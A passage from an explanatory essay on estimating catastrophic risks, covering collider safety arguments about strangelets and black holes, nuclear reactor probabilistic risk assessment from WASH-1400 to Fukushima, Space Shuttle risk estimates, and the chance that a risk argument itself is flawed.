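Jaffe and colleagues based their case for RHIC's safety mainly on theory, so that it would not depend on such bounds. For a disaster, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) would have to last long enough to do harm, their stable form would have to be negatively charged, and a collision would have to be able to make one. They thought each condition unlikely to hold, especially the last. Heavy-ion collisions are extremely hot and strangelets would be cold, so making one would be like making an ice cube in a furnace. Even in a model with assumptions deliberately chosen to favor strangelet production, the chance that RHIC would ever produce a typical dangerous strangelet was about 2 × 10⁻³⁵.

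They also calculated what the Moon's survival could show. It has no atmosphere and its surface is rich in iron, so heavy cosmic rays hit heavy nuclei there all the time. Even after allowing for nearly all the strangelets to break up, they got very different bounds depending on which lunar collisions they counted as equivalent to RHIC's:

| Lunar collisions counted as equivalent | Bound for RHIC's ten years |
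|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the energy of an older Brookhaven accelerator | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the same lower energy | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energy | 1 |

A bound of 1 is uninformative, because no probability is higher than 1. The reference class problem arises again here, since the more closely the natural collisions have to resemble RHIC's, the fewer there are to count. Jaffe and colleagues preferred the top row because theory, rather than evidence from the Moon, suggests that cooler, lower-energy collisions are more likely to make strangelets.

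The bound from supernovae has a different weakness because it assumes that strangelets survive until the surrounding gas forms a star. A strangelet might decay long before then but still last longer than a ten-millionth of a second, which would be enough for it to stop in matter near RHIC and start growing. The Moon's survival is evidence against such short-lived strangelets, unless collisions produce them only at the one speed that would guarantee their destruction on the Moon. Jaffe and colleagues thought that combination very contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, examined other ways the bounds could fail, and noted that these did not affect the theoretical arguments.

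RHIC supplied some of the missing evidence, but only after it had been switched on. Ellis and colleagues reported that collisions between copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, fitted the same "furnace" model as collisions between gold nuclei. This makes iron on the Moon a more reasonable stand-in for gold. The particles' speeds were also at least as widely spread as Jaffe and colleagues had assumed. These measurements are much more informative than the fact that RHIC ran without a disaster, because they test the assumptions behind the bound.

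### Kent's critique

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, thought both teams had badly misjudged what their bounds meant. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had less favourable figures for the Moon, and described bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003) pointed out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that nobody would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth.

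In a note added in 2015, Kent suggested how the mistake might have happened. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a catastrophe, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its survival would be almost impossible. The Moon's survival therefore rules out only a near-certain catastrophe, although 10,000 sounds like a huge margin. If the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving.

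Dar and his colleagues made a similar error when they concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". At a risk of 2 in a billion per year, the expected number of catastrophes over 500 million years is one, and the chance of at least one is about 63%.

Jaffe and colleagues removed the reassuring remarks after Kent criticised them, and the revised version does not try to decide how much risk is acceptable. But Kent understood that the US government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version, and Brookhaven's website was still directing readers to that version in April 2003. Mistakes of this kind are easy to make, and Kent's own paper misstated one of the bounds by a factor of two. He corrected it only twelve years later, when a reader queried the figure.

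Kent also asked how small the risk ought to be. The supernova bound over ten years is 2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives 120 expected deaths when multiplied by the six billion people then alive. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. He argued that a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everybody is at least as bad, since people normally prefer to avoid gambles with very large losses. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the three who had derived the bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. But the multiplication is a standard way to compare risks. The result is an upper limit on expected deaths, and Kent accepted that the true figure might well be zero.

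Kent derived a stricter limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the chance of an accident that might kill around five people below one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to the death of everyone on Earth would require a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If future generations count too, and ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, the limit becomes 10⁻²².

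The second figure depends on a guess about the next billion years, which Kent offered only as a starting point for discussion. The first assumes only that one death in a global catastrophe matters as much as one death from nuclear waste. It leaves out the benefits of the research, which Kent agreed might justify accepting more risk. He objected to the "asteroid test", which some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed. The test would allow any artificial risk of extinction smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry could not excuse killing 10,000 people a year by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

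Only one bound on strangelets, 10⁻²¹, meets Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. Jaffe and colleagues derived it by applying the supernova argument to iron nuclei at lower energies. The bound fails if strangelets decay too soon, so anyone who accepts Kent's limit has to rely partly on theory and decide how far to trust it.

### Why survivors always have a clean record

The argument so far has treated the Earth's survival as ordinary evidence. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) objected that this evidence is subject to an observation selection effect, because people can only find themselves in places that have not been destroyed. If vacuum decay wiped out the average region of space every 10,000 years, a few regions would still by chance last long enough for observers to appear, and all of those observers would look back on billions of years without a disaster.

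They solved this for most dangers by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or a lump of strange matter, and many stars are more than ten billion years old. Vacuum decay is harder to bound this way because its bubble would travel at the speed of light, so nobody could see that it had destroyed another star until it arrived here too.

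Tegmark and Bostrom dealt with vacuum decay by using the date when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were common, few regions would last that long, so most observers would live on planets that had formed much earlier. They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t, and multiplied it by the chance that a region would survive until then,

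e^(−t/τ)

where τ is the average time between disasters. If τ were 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in a thousand would find themselves on a planet that had formed as late as ours. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. They then took from Jaffe and colleagues the claim that nature triggers them at least a thousand times as often as accelerators would, and arrived at a bound of 10⁻¹² per year for accelerators.

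Kent's reply, *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005), showed that the argument does not work for disasters that only strike existing planets. If strangelets destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is just as likely to last 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence of the rate. Vacuum decay is different because it would also stop later planets from forming. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date only for vacuum decay and thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version.

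Kent also disputed the factor of a thousand, because on sufficiently cautious assumptions the review by Jaffe and colleagues supports only a factor of ten. This is a serious problem for the figure of 10⁻¹² but a much smaller one for vacuum decay, where Hut and Rees's count of collisions can be used instead. One decay per billion years would mean about 14 since the Big Bang, whereas the simple version of their argument allows about one, so correcting for the selection effect raises their upper limit on the risk only about fourteenfold and leaves it tiny.

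### Layers of argument about black holes

The argument that colliders won't produce black holes has changed more than the other safety arguments. In their review, Jaffe and colleagues calculated that gravity in a RHIC collision was too weak by a factor of 10²² to form one, and called the idea that any foreseeable accelerator might come close "a pipe dream". Within a few years, physicists were seriously discussing theories with extra dimensions, in which gravity becomes much stronger at tiny distances and the LHC might produce black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes how physicists abandoned old safety arguments and adopted new ones as the theory changed.

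In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) made the new case for safety through a series of arguments, each of which assumed that the previous one had failed.

They began with Stephen Hawking's prediction that black holes evaporate. A black hole produced by the LHC should last roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Nobody has observed this radiation, and Hawking's original derivation had weak points, but several other derivations give the same result. Quantum theory also gives a more general reason to expect evaporation, since something that forms out of ordinary particles can normally decay back into them.

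If this is wrong and the black holes are stable, most of them would carry an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks. Cosmic rays would also make such black holes, and matter slows charged objects in a well-understood way. Despite their speed, the lighter ones would have stopped inside the Earth and the heavier ones inside the Sun, yet both the Earth and the Sun still exist.

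This argument would fail only if the black holes lost their charge quickly. But the process that could remove the charge depends on much the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation, so those principles would have to hold for charge loss and fail for Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which that happens.

A neutral black hole made by a cosmic ray would pass straight through the Earth or the Sun, while a slow one made by the LHC might stay. How fast it grew would depend on the distance at which gravity returned to its normal strength. If this distance were less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would not do serious damage to the Earth before the Sun died. If it were more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, the very dense remains of burnt-out stars, which can stop even neutral black holes.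 Yet astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of the arguments applies whatever the distance is.

Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole would grow at the fastest plausible rate inside the Earth and the slowest inside white dwarfs. They also argued from neutron stars, which are denser still, but this argument depends on less certain facts about cosmic rays. Since the white dwarfs are far away and their destruction would not have harmed us, the selection effect does not undermine the evidence.

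They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", but gave no probability. To calculate one, they would have needed to know how likely quantum theory is to fail in exactly the required way, and there is no data on that. The layers of argument still make the case much stronger than a single argument would, because several unlikely things would have to be true together for the collider to be dangerous. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg agreed in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), but did not think this settled whether the LHC was safe.

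Ellis and colleagues went further and wrote that black holes presented "no conceivable danger". Four of the five worked at CERN, and one of them was Mangano, so this was hardly an independent check. John Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the result of the safety reviews had been a "foregone conclusion". People who are sure of the answer are less likely to find a mistake, though that doesn't make the calculations wrong, and outsiders can check them.

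A more powerful collider also needs a new calculation, since cosmic rays become rarer as their energy rises. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016) made this calculation for a proposed machine with about seven times the LHC's energy in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider*. They ruled out charged stable black holes and again used white dwarfs and neutron stars to constrain neutral ones.

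### Asteroids and the limits of nature's record

Asteroid impacts are easier to estimate because small ones are common, and astronomers can count craters and asteroids to see how quickly impacts become rarer as size increases. Suppose, for illustration, that asteroids 100 metres across hit the Earth every 2,500 years, and that each tenfold increase in diameter makes impacts 200 times rarer. Asteroids 1 kilometre across would then hit every 500,000 years, and those 10 kilometres across every 100 million years. The last figure matches the estimate of 10⁻⁸ per year that Kent cites.

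This is an estimate of the probability, whereas the collider arguments give only upper bounds. It is also easier to test, because a mistake in the method would probably show up in the number of smaller impacts. Ord and colleagues recommend such tests for risk calculations in general. The strangelet calculations can't be tested this way, because a strangelet would either consume the whole planet or do nothing, which leaves no smaller disasters to count.

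Few other technologies have a natural record as good as the one for colliders. Tegmark and Bostrom warned that their bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology, which become possible only once someone develops the technology. Natural epidemics vary widely in size, and their history provides some evidence of how diseases spread, but a laboratory can combine traits that have never occurred together in nature. There are no comparable natural events to count for advanced AI. Reactors like those in power stations do not occur in nature, and neither do spacecraft, but the parts of both fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates.

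## Adding up component failures in reactors and the Space Shuttle

In the early years of nuclear power, engineers had too little experience with reactor parts to calculate the chance of an accident, so the US government asked experts to estimate it. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory completed WASH-740, a study for Congress of what the worst accident could do. It estimated that 3,400 people could die if a reactor lost its cooling water and both the emergency cooling and the containment building (the airtight shell meant to keep radioactivity in) failed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts on how likely this was, and they put it at about one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). The AEC admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact value (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor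 Safety Study*).

In 1950 a committee of the AEC's safety advisers had already used the figure of one in a million, writing that it would stop worrying about a reactor disaster if someone could show that the chance was that low. As in the story of Compton and the atomic bomb, the risk people were willing to accept was almost the same as the risk they later estimated, though no calculation connected the two.

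Congress asked for an update of WASH-740 in 1964, and this time the AEC tried to calculate the probability of a major accident. A contractor working from the short operating record concluded that one would happen no more than once in 500 reactor-years, which would allow up to two a year in a future fleet of 1,000 reactors. Another estimate combined judgement with data on failed parts and put the probability between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion. The two results were consistent, since the contractor's figure was only an upper bound, but they left the probability almost entirely uncertain. The AEC's staff considered them useless, and the agency did not publish the update.

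### Fault trees and event trees

A better method came from the US ballistic missile programme, for which engineers at Bell Labs, a telephone company's research laboratory, devised the fault tree in 1962. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Wellock reproduces Bell's simple example of a household hot-water tank that bursts. This happens only if the relief valve fails to open (A) and the gas burner keeps heating the water. The burner keeps heating if the temperature sensor fails (B), or the controller fails (C), or the gas valve fails to close (D). The probability of a burst is therefore

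F = A × (B + C + D)

In the tree, "and" means multiplying probabilities and "or" means adding them. (Adding overcounts cases in which two things fail at once, but the error is tiny when the probabilities are small.) As an invented example, if B, C and D each have a 1 in 100 chance of happening in a year and the relief valve sticks 1 time in 1,000, the chance of a burst is 0.001 × 0.03, or 3 in 100,000 a year. The probabilities in such a calculation can come from observing many sensors, controllers and valves, even if nobody has ever seen a tank burst.

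The tree also shows which repairs would reduce the risk most. Halving the relief valve's failure rate halves the risk, while halving the sensor's reduces it by only a sixth.

An event tree runs in the opposite direction. It starts with something going wrong and follows what happens next, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works. Reactors need safeguards even after the chain reaction has stopped, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat. Unless water carries this heat away, the core, which contains the fuel, will eventually melt.

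Suppose that a main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two emergency pumps should then start, and either one can cool the core by itself. If both fail, the core melts, and the containment building either holds the radioactivity in or lets it out. The event tree needs a probability for each branch, and a fault tree can supply it. If each pump fails once in 1,000 attempts to start it, and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million. If the containment then fails 1 time in 10, the yearly chance of a large release by this route is

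0.001 × 0.000001 × 0.1 = 10⁻¹⁰

or 1 in 10 billion. Analysts repeat this for every starting event they can think of and add up the results. The whole procedure is called probabilistic risk assessment, or PRA.

### Safeguards that fail together

The pumps in this example look extremely safe because the calculation assumes that they fail independently. But a flood could stop both, or a technician could leave both switched off after maintenance. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards.

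Suppose that 5% of each pump's failures have a cause that also stops the other pump. The chance that both fail for a shared reason is then

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005

or 5 in 100,000. The chance that they fail separately is still about one in a million, so it adds very little. The pair is therefore about 50 times less reliable than the simple multiplication suggested, even though each pump is exactly as reliable as before.

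Adding a third identical pump would hardly help. If the pumps failed independently, the chance of losing all three would be one in a billion, but if the shared causes stop all the pumps, it stays close to 5 in 100,000. A pump of a different design with a separate power supply would help much more. The result also depends heavily on the 5% share, which is hard to measure because such failures are rare. If the true share were 1%, both pumps would fail about 1 time in 100,000, and if it were 10%, about 1 time in 10,000.

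A dispute around 1970 over emergency reactor shutdowns shows how badly a calculation can go wrong. In an emergency shutdown, or scram, operators or automatic systems push control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction quickly. The reactor manufacturer General Electric (GE) claimed that the odds of a scram failing when needed were less than 1 in 400 trillion. Experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the figure between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, estimated about 1 in 1,000 after including causes that could disable several components at once, such as electrical fires and manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect had already disabled the scram relays at a reactor in West Germany. Stephen Hanauer, a senior AEC adviser, told his superiors that GE was using "fake probabilities".

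In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around electrical cables. The fire damaged the cables of many safety systems at once, including the emergency core cooling of one reactor. The operators kept the core covered with water by using a pump intended for another purpose.

### The Reactor Safety Study

By 1972 the AEC was under pressure to defend its claim that the worst accidents were too unlikely to consider. It hired Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct a full PRA. Several AEC leaders wanted the study to reassure the public. One commissioner, James Ramey, joked about its results, "If it shows just one human life, I'm against it."

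In May 1973 Rasmussen told the commissioners that the probability of a meltdown with serious health effects was roughly one in a million. Wellock calls this "more judgment than method", because Rasmussen's team had done little of the fault-tree work. The August 1974 draft put the probability of any core melt at 1 in 17,000 per reactor-year. Although the earlier figure covered only meltdowns with serious health effects, people in the AEC and the industry had come to think of any meltdown as a one-in-a-million event, and the new figure surprised even Rasmussen.

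The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published the final version later that year as the *Reactor Safety Study*, also known as WASH-1400. The study involved 60 people, took three years and cost about four million dollars. The team examined two reactors in detail and used event trees to define thousands of possible accidents. They then used data on pumps, pipes, valves, maintenance errors and operator errors to calculate the chance that each safety system would fail.

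The Reactor Safety Study estimated the frequency of core melts at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, with a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000. At the central estimate, the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by about 1980 would together have a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The study calculated that most core melts would kill nobody outside the plant, and that an accident that quickly killed 1,000 people or more had a probability of only 1 in 100 million per reactor-year.

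The trees also changed which failures engineers worried about. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures turned out to contribute more to the risk than the sudden break of a very large pipe, which regulators had concentrated on. In one of the two reactors, the biggest contributor was a valve problem, which the owners of similar reactors soon dealt with.

Far more people read the executive summary than the study itself. The summary compared reactors with plane crashes, dam failures and hurricanes, and concluded that such events were about 10,000 times more likely than nuclear plants to kill large numbers of people. It put the chance of 100 reactors killing 1,000 people in a year at one in a million, the same as for a meteorite. These comparisons counted deaths soon after an accident and left out later cancers. They also set well-measured risks like plane crashes beside a calculation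 that nobody had been able to test.

### The Lewis Committee

In 1977, criticism of WASH-1400 led the NRC to appoint a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis that included critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) supported the use of fault trees and event trees but thought that WASH-1400 had "greatly understated" the uncertainty of its results. They could not tell whether its core-melt probability was too high or too low.

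This was because the committee had found errors in both directions, and nobody could say which were larger. The study had probably not allowed enough for common-cause failures, and the committee was not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little to the risk as the study claimed. But the study also left out operators' ability to improvise, as they had at Browns Ferry, and it often used the cautious assumptions that regulators preferred.

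The committee's harshest criticism was of a calculation of the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter the core. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion (10⁻¹²). If 1% of single failures were a sign that all the rods had failed, the answer would be 1 in a million (10⁻⁶). Rasmussen's team treated these as lower and upper limits and took a geometric average, which means multiplying them and taking the square root:

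√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

This is one in a billion. An ordinary average of the same two limits gives about one in two million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues saw no good reason to choose one average over the other, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". For the failure of the whole scram system, they preferred to start from experience. In 659 reactor-years, one scram system had been found out of action, during a test in Germany. From this the NRC's staff had estimated that a scram would fail about 6 times in 100,000 attempts, four or five times the figure in WASH-1400.

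The study also relied on judgement in many other places. Engineers supplied a subjective probability when there was no data on a part. Lewis and colleagues accepted this as necessary, and pointed out that racetrack odds are also subjective probabilities and match the results of races very well over time. They were more concerned about events nobody had experienced, such as the steel vessel around the core bursting. They also complained that the study did not clearly label which numbers came from data, which from models and which from opinion. Anyone checking a calculation had great difficulty following it through the report.

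The team might also have missed an important kind of accident. No list of accidents can be complete, and the committee disagreed about how much this mattered. Some members argued that reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years, so warning signs of any major omission should have begun to appear. They thought the omitted accidents might raise the risk by a small multiple at most. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could use PRA to show with high confidence that the risk of a core melt was far below what experience alone could establish.

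The NRC accepted the committee's findings in January 1979. In a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did "not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk. It still supported wider use of PRA and told its staff to use the method mainly to compare designs and accidents with one another.

Ten weeks later a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. According to the NRC's short history *The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the reputation of WASH-1400, since the report had identified small leaks and operator error as important causes of meltdowns. Several official inquiries then recommended more use of PRA.

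### The calculations and the accident record

Reactors have now run long enough for a rough comparison between the calculated risk and what has happened. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), cites a count of 15,400 reactor-years worldwide by 2012. According to GRS, a German nuclear safety organisation, 415 reactors now operate. Adding about that many reactor-years for each year since 2012 brings the total to roughly 21,000. At the calculated risk of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, we would expect about one core melt in that many reactor-years.

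The actual number depends on what people count as an accident:

| What to count | Number | Rate over 21,000 reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| All core damage on a 2011 list by the physicist Thomas Cochran, including partial melts in early and experimental reactors | 11 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011) | 5 | 1 in 4,200 |
| The same accidents, with Fukushima's three reactors counted as one | 3 | 1 in 7,000 |

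Fukushima counts as three meltdowns in an estimate of how often cores melt. It is closer to one accident in a test of a calculated rate, because the meltdowns were not independent. A single tsunami flooded the backup power supplies of neighbouring reactors, a common-cause failure that affected most of the site. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be about a 9% chance of three or more separate accidents by now. The record therefore suggests that WASH-1400's figure was somewhat too low for the world's reactors, but not by a huge factor. The rates in the lower two rows fall within the study's own range, though 1 in 4,200 is only just inside it.

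Critics of PRA see a larger error. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events where a rate of 1 in 10,000 would have predicted about one. It also calculates that accidents costing more than a billion dollars are about 100 times as frequent as the industry's figures indicate. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies have found that PRA dramatically underestimates accident risk.

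The hundredfold gap is hard to interpret because the cost of an accident and the melting of a core are different things. The 2012 analysis used 99 incidents at many kinds of nuclear facility, including reactor shutdowns forced by corroded pumps. WASH-1400's damage figures covered evacuation, decontamination and lost land outside the plant, but not the plant itself. An accident like Three Mile Island, which ruined an expensive reactor but did little damage outside the plant, could therefore count as a billion-dollar accident in the 2012 analysis and a minor one in WASH-1400.

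Siu and colleagues object more generally that dividing accidents by reactor-years treats all reactors as alike, which is the reference class problem again. Chernobyl was a Soviet design very different from American power reactors, and even among American reactors of one broad type, PRAs give core-damage frequencies that differ by a factor of about 20. American reactors have had one core melt, at Three Mile Island, in nearly 5,000 reactor-years so far. At WASH-1400's rate, the chance of at least one melt in 5,000 reactor-years would be about 22%, so the American record is consistent with the study. But one accident is too few to estimate the rate precisely. From that one melt in the 3,840 reactor-years up to the time of their analysis, Siu and colleagues calculated a 90% range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250 per reactor-year.

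They also point out that reactors change. American PRAs from the mid-1990s implied an average risk of core damage of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. A review of more recent results for 61 reactors gave an average of about 1 in 20,000. The estimate fell partly because owners had fixed weaknesses and partly because the models had improved. The earlier WASH-1400 gave the same figure as the review, but largely by coincidence, since it did not quantify the contributions from fires and earthquakes.

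The objection about design is a good one, but foreign accidents are still relevant. The reactors that melted down at Fukushima had an American design, and similar ones operate in the United States. Siu and colleagues agree that a large gap between PRA estimates and the worldwide accident record should make analysts re-examine their methods.

Their claim that "PRAs do not make predictions" is less convincing. They compare a PRA to a calculation that seven is the most likely total when rolling two dice, which does not mean that the next roll will be a seven. That is true of a single roll, but a gambler whose dice keep coming up twelve should start to doubt that they are fair. Siu and colleagues also use PRA results to put the chance of core damage somewhere in the United States at about 1 in 200 per year, and accidents can count as evidence against that estimate.

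Their strongest argument is that the NRC often uses PRA to estimate how much a proposed change to a plant would alter the risk. Analysts run the same model with and without the change, so many of the model's errors affect both results and largely cancel. A PRA can also help find a weak valve or a badly placed cable even when its estimate of the total risk is wrong by a factor of ten.

The parts of a PRA are much easier to test than the total. When the NRC compared the failure rates that analysts had assumed for selected components with the rates in operation, it found them generally consistent. The reliability of whole safety systems also agreed reasonably well for four of the five types it compared. Early experts' guesses about how often accidents would begin turned out to be too high. So the inputs have a fairly good record, and most of the doubt concerns the way failures combine and the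 accidents that nobody put in the tree. The uncertainty ranges that analysts publish usually cover only the inputs, and even those commonly span a factor of ten. (Researchers adapting PRA to advanced AI have far less data on component failures to begin with.)

### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

WASH-1400 took many of its methods from the Department of Defense and NASA, but by the time NASA built the Space Shuttle, it had largely stopped calculating the probability of disaster. In the 1960s a contractor had estimated that the Apollo programme had less than a 5% chance of landing people on the Moon and bringing them home. NASA's leaders decided that such estimates did more harm than good. Six of Apollo's seven attempted landings then succeeded.

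On 28 January 1986 the Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix on the Shuttle's reliability for its report. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

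Feynman looked for the reasoning behind the managers' figure. A NASA safety document gave the argument that because the Shuttle carried people, the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman pointed out that this could mean either that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The managers' figure looked calculated, but it had no derivation that anyone could check.

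The higher estimates were better supported. The officer responsible for protecting the public around the launch site had found 121 failures in the record of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Many of those were early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 might be fair for a mature rocket. Very careful selection and inspection of parts might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

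Engineers disagreed with one another. For the Shuttle's main engines alone, the manufacturer's engineers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while engineers at the NASA centre in charge of the engines estimated 1 in 300. In a memoir, Feynman described asking three engineers and their manager to write down their figures separately, a very informal version of the structured methods researchers use to collect expert estimates. The engineers' answers were close to 1 in 200 or 1 in 300. The manager wrote that the risk could not be quantified and, when pressed, said 1 in 100,000.

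Feynman also criticised how NASA had interpreted its successful flights. Hot gas had damaged the O-rings on several earlier missions, once burning through a third of the radius. Tests suggested that a seal would hold until the damage was three times as deep, and managers called this a safety factor of three. A safety factor is normally the load a part can carry divided by the load engineers expect it to carry. But the designers had expected no burning, so any damage showed that they did not understand the joint. The safe return of earlier flights was weak evidence that the next would be safe, particularly since *Challenger* launched in much colder weather.

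The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost two orbiters, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or one in every 68 flights. The chance of losing two or more in 135 flights is about 39% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but about one in a million if it is 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. The record is therefore long enough to rule out the managers' estimate, though much too short to distinguish a risk of 1 in 50 from 1 in 100.

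After *Challenger*, NASA returned to PRA. In 1990 the engineers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck completed a study for NASA of the tiles that protected the Shuttle from heat during reentry. They calculated that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk, and identified insulation falling from the fuel tank and boosters as one of the dangers. In 2003 a piece of foam insulation from the fuel tank made a hole in *Columbia*'s wing, and the Shuttle broke up during reentry, killing all seven aboard. The foam had hit a panel on the front edge of the wing rather than a tile, so the analysts had identified the kind of danger but not exactly where it would strike.

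Near the end of the programme, NASA's analysts estimated the risk of earlier versions of the Shuttle by removing later improvements from their PRA of the current one. They estimated a risk of about 1 in 10 per flight for the early missions, including *Challenger*'s last, and about 1 in 90 for the final ones. If these estimates are right, even the engineers who had said 1 in 100 were too optimistic about the Shuttle at the time. But with a risk of 1 in 10, NASA would have had only about an 8% chance of completing the 24 successful flights before *Challenger*, so either it was lucky or the retrospective figure is too high. The analysts also already knew how both Shuttles had been lost, so the flight record can't confirm their estimates as it could confirm a forecast.

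### Why some of the estimates did better

For reactors, calculation gave a better estimate than expert opinion. American commercial reactors had run for perhaps 500 reactor-years before Three Mile Island. If the chance of a meltdown was one in a million per reactor-year, as people in the AEC had come to believe, the chance of one by then was 1 in 2,000. By WASH-1400's figure it was 1 in 40, which is still unlikely but 50 times more likely than the AEC figure implied. WASH-1400 had also identified which kinds of failure to expect.

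The engineers' judgement of the Shuttle's risk came close to its actual record, while the official figure was wrong by a factor of more than a thousand. The engineers had no complete calculation, but they knew how often rockets failed and had seen parts come back damaged. The managers had started from how safe a crewed vehicle needed to be. A calculation can be just as unrealistic when it leaves out the ways safeguards fail together, as GE's did when it put the chance of a failed scram at 1 in 400 trillion.

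It also matters whether a method can produce an answer its sponsors do not want. The AEC and Rasmussen both expected his team to confirm that meltdowns were one-in-a-million events. The team's failure data and fault trees gave a much higher probability, and they published it.

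## The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

General Electric's figure of 1 in 400 trillion for a failed reactor shutdown was wrong because of what the calculation left out, and more careful arithmetic would not have fixed it. Any calculated probability can be wrong in this way. When the calculated probability is very small, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than the number itself.

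Ord and colleagues put this into a short formula. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the argument behind the calculation is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". Analysts who calculate a risk arrive at P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if their argument is sound. People deciding whether to go ahead need P(X), which also covers the possibility that it isn't.

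Suppose a safety report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and gives that another 1 in 1,000. The formula becomes

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, it would be about a thousand times more likely that the argument had been flawed than that a one in a billion event had occurred.

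The correction hardly affects larger probabilities, such as the 3.1% for asteroid 2024 YR4. But it also applies to claims that something is impossible, like Bethe's about the atmosphere, because these set P(X | A) to zero but do not change the second term. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, CERN's chief scientific officer told *The New Yorker* in 2007 that CERN officials had instructions to call the probability of an LHC disaster zero, rather than very small.

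### Errors of theory, model and calculation

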